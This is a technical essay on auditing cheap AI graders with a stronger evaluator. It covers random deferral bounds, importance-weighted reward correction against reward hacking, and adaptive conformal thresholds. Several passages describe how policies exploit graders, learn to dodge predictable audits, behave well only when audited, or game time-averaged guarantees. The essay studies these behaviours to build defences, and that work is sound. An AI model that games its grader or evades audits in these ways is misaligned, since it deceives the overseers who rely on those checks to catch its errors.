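Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a version of this for training. They consider a policy that learns from the approvals of a fixed, imperfect grader. A training record of every output, approval, probability and gradient has the same distribution whether all the approved outputs are correct or some are not, so an alarm based on it would go off equally often in either case. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong approvals without also risking fewer correct outputs.

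The company therefore needs labels on inputs the grader would have accepted. It can get them with audits, in which it sends randomly chosen inputs to the evaluator regardless of the grader's confidence.

### The versioned uniform explorer

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, worked out what random deferral can guarantee. One of their examples is a smart speaker that handles easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a large model on a server. Each of T rounds goes as follows:

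1. An adversary who has seen all earlier rounds chooses an input and the evaluator's verdict on it.
2. The grader sees the input and passes, flags or defers it.
3. If the grader deferred, it learns the evaluator's verdict. Otherwise it learns nothing.

The grader has a list of N candidate rules. Each rule answers "pass", "flag" or "defer" on every input, and one of them always defers. Gangrade and colleagues compare the grader with the rule that defers least often among those that make no errors on the whole stream. They count the grader's errors and its excess deferrals, meaning those beyond the number that rule would have made.

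Their algorithm, the versioned uniform explorer, keeps every rule with no observed error. If all the remaining rules agree on an input, the grader gives their answer. If they differ, it defers with probability p and otherwise returns any verdict, "pass" or "flag", that a remaining rule gives. After deferring, it removes every rule that gave a wrong verdict.

Suppose three rules remain, and on database transcripts one rule passes them, one flags them and one defers. The grader may pass many of these transcripts before the coin makes it defer one. If the evaluator flags that transcript, the grader removes the rule that passed it but keeps the rule that deferred, because deferring was not an error.

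### Errors and excess deferrals

Whenever a remaining rule gives a wrong verdict, it disagrees with the best error-free rule, which the algorithm never removes. The grader therefore tosses the coin, and with probability p it defers the case and the wrong rule is removed. On average, a rule gives at most (1 − p)/p wrong verdicts before the one that gets it removed. Every error by the grader repeats a wrong verdict from some remaining rule, so the expected number of errors is at most N(1 − p)/p. The coin causes all the excess deferrals, which average at most pT.

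With ten rules, a million inputs and p = 1%, the limits are 990 expected errors and 10,000 expected excess deferrals. Gangrade and colleagues' theorem bounds the actual totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, there are at most 9N ln(2N/δ)/p errors, or about 54,000 in this example with δ = 0.05, and at most about 10,300 excess deferrals. The constant in the error bound is loose, since applying the union bound directly to the coin tosses gives a limit of about 5,300.

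These limits hold even against an adaptive adversary, as long as it chooses the input and the verdict before the grader tosses the coin.

A lower p means fewer deferrals but more errors. Setting p to √(N/T) limits each to about √(NT) on average, or 3,200 in the example. Gangrade and colleagues proved that the product of the two limits must grow at least in proportion to T, so no algorithm can improve on how this trade-off grows with T.

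To see why, suppose a stream contains only one kind of transcript. In one scenario, the evaluator passes every transcript, so each deferral is unnecessary. In another, it flags one in 1,000 at random, so only deferring every transcript avoids all errors. The grader can tell these scenarios apart only by deferring. By Gangrade and colleagues' formula, a grader that averages 1,000 deferrals over a million rounds in the first scenario makes at least 134 errors on average in the second. If it averages only 100 deferrals in the first, it makes at least 1,350 errors on average in a version of the second where the evaluator flags one transcript in 100.

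The bound also grows in proportion to the number of rules, so a list of 600 allows up to 59,400 expected errors at p = 1%. It is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid this growth without a worse dependence on T. A neural network has far too many possible settings to list, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a grader that can choose among all of them.

### When no candidate rule matches the evaluator

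Earlier version-space methods assume that the grader's class includes the evaluator's rule. Gangrade and colleagues assume only that the class includes a rule that defers whenever its verdict would be wrong, and a rule that always defers qualifies. Suppose no candidate can judge database transcripts, but one judges web transcripts correctly and defers the rest. The grader can match that rule by permanently deferring database transcripts. *Knows What It Knows*, by contrast, treats deferral as a temporary step towards learning the right answer.

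But requiring a rule with no errors is a problem when the evaluator is noisy. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the evaluator, a rule that always returned the evaluator's majority verdict would have only about a one in 60,000 chance of agreeing with a single evaluator run on each of 1,000 transcripts. The best error-free rule might then be to defer everything, and matching that rule would save no evaluator calls.

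Gangrade and colleagues had this problem in their experiments because none of the 600 candidate rules was free of errors. They removed a rule only when its observed errors exceeded a small tolerated share plus a margin for chance. In one experiment, the grader used data from eight gas sensors and the evaluator was a model that used all 16. The grader performed nearly as well as the best rules chosen in hindsight with every label, but the theorem doesn't cover this more tolerant version of the method.

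### How many errors happen before an audit finds one

The coin argument also works without a list of rules. Suppose the grader always passes a certain kind of transcript that the evaluator would flag. If the company audits a random 1% of the transcripts the grader would accept, it first detects the fault, on average, at the hundredth transcript of that kind. The evaluator replaces the grader's verdict on that transcript, but the roughly 99 earlier wrong verdicts stand.

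The chance of at least one detection in n such transcripts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299. Certifying a 1% error rate also takes 299 clean labels, because the equation is the same. The table assumes 800,000 accepted transcripts a day and GPT-6 Astra's price of $12 per 1,000 judgments.

| Audit rate | Wrong verdicts by first detection, on average | Wrong verdicts for a 95% chance of detection | Daily audit cost |
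|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | $10 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | $96 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | $480 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 | $1,920 |

Evaluating the 200,000 transcripts that the grader defers for low confidence costs $2,400, so a 1% audit adds only 4% to the bill.

Rarer faults take longer to detect, although the average number of wrong verdicts before detection is the same. At a 1% audit rate, a fault that occurs 800 times a day takes about three hours to find on average, and one that occurs once a day takes 100 days.

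Audits can also bound the number of errors the grader makes in a day. If a 1% audit finds no disagreement, the company can say with 95% confidence that the grader was wrong on fewer than 299 of the 800,000 transcripts, or about 0.04%. This holds even if the policy changed during the day, because a transcript's chance of being audited doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. The bound is weak for rare violations. If the day's traffic contained 1,000 of them, the grader could have missed 298.

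The company can audit some kinds of transcript more often than others if it weights each difference between the audited label and the predicted label by the inverse of the audit rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the estimated average then stays unbiased even if the model that predicts the labels is wrong, as long as the company draws the audits independently, with probabilities fixed beforehand.

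*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) derives the audit rates that minimise the noise in such an estimate. When scores are 0 or 1, the best rate is proportional to the square root of the probability that the two verdicts disagree. If that probability is 4% for one kind of transcript and 0.01% for another, the company should audit the first kind 20 times as often. But the company estimates these probabilities from what it already knows, so it may give the lowest rate to a group that contains an undiscovered fault. If that rate is 0.1%, the grader gives an average of 1,000 wrong verdicts by the time an audit catches one. I'd therefore set the minimum rate according to how many undetected errors the company can tolerate, and use the formula only to allocate the remaining audits.

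### Correcting the reward

When the policy trains on the verdicts, audits can also correct the reward. Let f be the grader's score for an output, e the evaluator's score, and p the audit probability. The corrected reward is

- f, if no audit takes place
- f + (e − f)/p, if an audit takes place

The cascade adds the correction (e − f)/p with probability p, so the average reward is f + (e − f) = e. Suppose p is 5% and the grader approves a bad output, so f = 1 and e = 0. The policy receives a reward of 1 with probability 95% and −19 with probability 5%, for an average of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, which equals the evaluator's score. Outputs that the cascade defers for low confidence get the evaluator's score directly.

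This calculation applies to each output separately, so it holds however much training changes the policy, unlike a certificate for the original policy. The policy therefore no longer gains, on average, by producing outputs that the grader wrongly approves.

Auditing adds a variance of (e − f)²(1 − p)/p to an output's reward, where e is the evaluator's score, f is the grader's score and p is the probability of an audit. The added variance is zero when the two scores agree. When one score is 1 and the other is 0, it is 19 at p = 5% and 99 at p = 1%. If the grader is wrong on 2% of outputs and p is 5%, the average added variance is 0.38, while the variance of the evaluator's own yes-or-no scores is at most 0.25. If the policy shifts until the grader is wrong on half of its outputs, the average rises to 9.5, so the correction is noisiest when the policy is exploiting the grader most.

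### Training with audited rewards

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several audit schemes on tasks where a model could pass a simple automatic check without solving the problem. A stronger check served as the evaluator. When training started, the simple check was already wrongly approving about a quarter of the models' answers.

Random audits with a fixed penalty failed to keep wrong approvals down. On the programming tasks, an approved answer earned a reward of 3.5, a failed but well-formed answer earned 0.5, and a wrongly approved answer caught by an audit earned −2.5. When a third of approved answers were audited at random, wrong approvals rose to between 46% and 56% of all answers late in training, compared with 53% without audits. This was probably because a wrongly approved answer still earned 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5, or about 1.5 on average, which is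 three times the reward for a failed but well-formed answer.

Dividing the correction by p removes that advantage. On arithmetic tasks with 28% of approved answers audited, wrong approvals still made up 15% of answers in a single run when the corrected reward averaged the same as the reward for an honest failure. Equal rewards stop reinforcing wrongly approved answers but may not train the policy to stop producing them. When the corrected reward averaged less than the reward for an honest failure, wrong approvals fell below 1% in all three runs.

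The noise still seems to have hurt accuracy on new problems, which in those three runs ended 6 to 12 points lower than under a scheme that grouped answers by problem and first audited the groups with few approvals. Training reinforces wrongly approved answers most in such groups, because it compares each answer with the others in its group. Auditing every approved answer gave results within about two points of this targeted scheme, so the lower accuracy probably came from random sampling and not from the stricter reward. But the targeted scheme doesn't reproduce the average of a full audit, and it failed on the programming tasks when it could audit only 10% of approved answers.

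Dividing the rewards within a group by their standard deviation, a common step in training, can also spoil the correction. One very negative reward increases the standard deviation, which limits that reward's effect and makes undetected wrong approvals in the same group look good by comparison. Under the corrected reward, wrong approvals late in training were at 19% with this step and 0.8% without it. Li and colleagues therefore advise against using this step with the correction.

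Frequent audits also worked better in other experiments. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) penalized policies for rewards that a more reliable grader didn't support, keeping the audit probability times the size of the penalty constant. Raising the probability from 2% to 20% improved the policies' win rate with a separate judge by about four percentage points, while rare audits with large penalties barely helped. Per audit, random auditing worked as well as auditing every output on which two reward models differed by more than a fixed threshold. Under the threshold rule, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold, an early sign that policies may learn to avoid predictable audits.

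Moya and colleagues used audits to correct the direction of each training update instead of the reward. In their small digit-replacement task, the grader checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed the grader but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the approved answers raised correctness to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them.

### What random audits can't prevent

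Random audits work only if the policy can't predict which transcripts will be audited. If the company audits every hundredth transcript, or if audited requests run noticeably slower while the policy is still writing, the policy can behave well only when it is being audited. The system should therefore wait until the output is complete before choosing at random whether to audit it.

The evaluator's verdict also has to arrive in time. Gangrade and colleagues assume that it arrives before the next input. If a person takes two days to review each audited transcript and the fault occurs 800 times a day, the grader can give another 1,600 wrong verdicts before anyone learns of the fault. In training, a late verdict can arrive after the update it was supposed to correct.

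Some actions do irreversible harm the first time, so repeated chances to detect them don't help. With a 1% audit rate, an agent that deletes a production database once has a 99% chance of escaping the audit, and a large negative reward afterwards wouldn't restore the data. To stop such an action with 95% probability through random audits alone, the company would have to audit 95% of actions of that kind and hold each one until the verdict arrived.

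The corrected reward also inherits the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator approves a bad output, the audit finds no disagreement and training reinforces the output.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The evaluator's labels can also keep the deferral threshold up to date. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to a stream that changes over time. Instead of keeping one cutoff for its sets of verdicts, as split conformal prediction does, adaptive conformal inference changes the error level used to compute the cutoff after every input:

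αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the latest set left out the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, an error lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which makes later sets larger. A correct set raises αₜ by 0.00025, so 19 correct sets cancel one error.

The proof uses the fact that αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every verdict, so it can't be wrong and αₜ rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must be wrong and αₜ falls. The total change in αₜ over T inputs is γ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. Because that change is limited, the observed error rate must satisfy

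|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If α₁ is also 5%, the limit is 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 inputs and 0.02 percentage points after a million. This limit holds for every possible sequence of inputs, including one produced by a policy that sees each verdict. In Gibbs and Candès' tests on stock prices, the method kept its error rate near the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level failed to do so for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

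However, the guarantee covers only the average over time. A policy could produce 3,800 harmless transcripts that the grader judges correctly, raising αₜ from 0.05 to 1, and then 200 violations that the grader passes, bringing αₜ back to 0.05. If the grader is extremely confident throughout, it accepts all 4,000 transcripts, and the average error rate is exactly 5% even though the last 200 verdicts are all wrong. As with split conformal prediction, all the errors can also fall on inputs the grader accepts.

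### Conformal methods with missing labels

Adaptive conformal inference needs a label after every input. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) handles missing labels by updating only when a label arrives and dividing the update by the probability of observing that label, as in the corrected reward. With 1% audits and γ = 0.005, one observed error would lower αₜ by 0.475, almost half its range. Dividing γ by 100 makes the steps small again, but the threshold then takes about 100 times as long to adapt.

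*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) requires less information. The learner finds out whether each prediction set contains the true label, but sees the label only if it does. A monitor gets neither kind of feedback on the verdicts it accepts.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) studies a setting that matches the cascade. On each input, the system either returns a set of possible labels or requests the true label, but never both. Over T inputs, the algorithm requests labels at random with probability T^(−1/3), which is 1% for a million inputs. It uses each label to calculate the loss every candidate threshold would have had, then divides these losses by the request probability to estimate each threshold's total score. It chooses thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.

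The score rewards a threshold for including the true label and for keeping the set small, and a parameter β controls the balance. With M candidate thresholds, the expected share of inputs on which the system returns a set containing the true label is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

For a million inputs, 32 thresholds and β = 95%, this is 90.3%. Queries count as failures in this share.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a small model had to classify as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The model's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on adversarially rewritten prompts. The method used labels on about 5% of inputs, and its sets were only somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. But the sets were often too large to serve as verdicts. With 64 thresholds and β = 75%, they included the right label for 72% of the rewritten prompts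 and contained an average of three of the 14 labels. The guaranteed share for this stream of 6,404 prompts was only 48%.

The guarantee also assumes an oblivious adversary, so it doesn't cover a policy that learns from the verdicts. The adversary may still know the grader and the algorithm in full.
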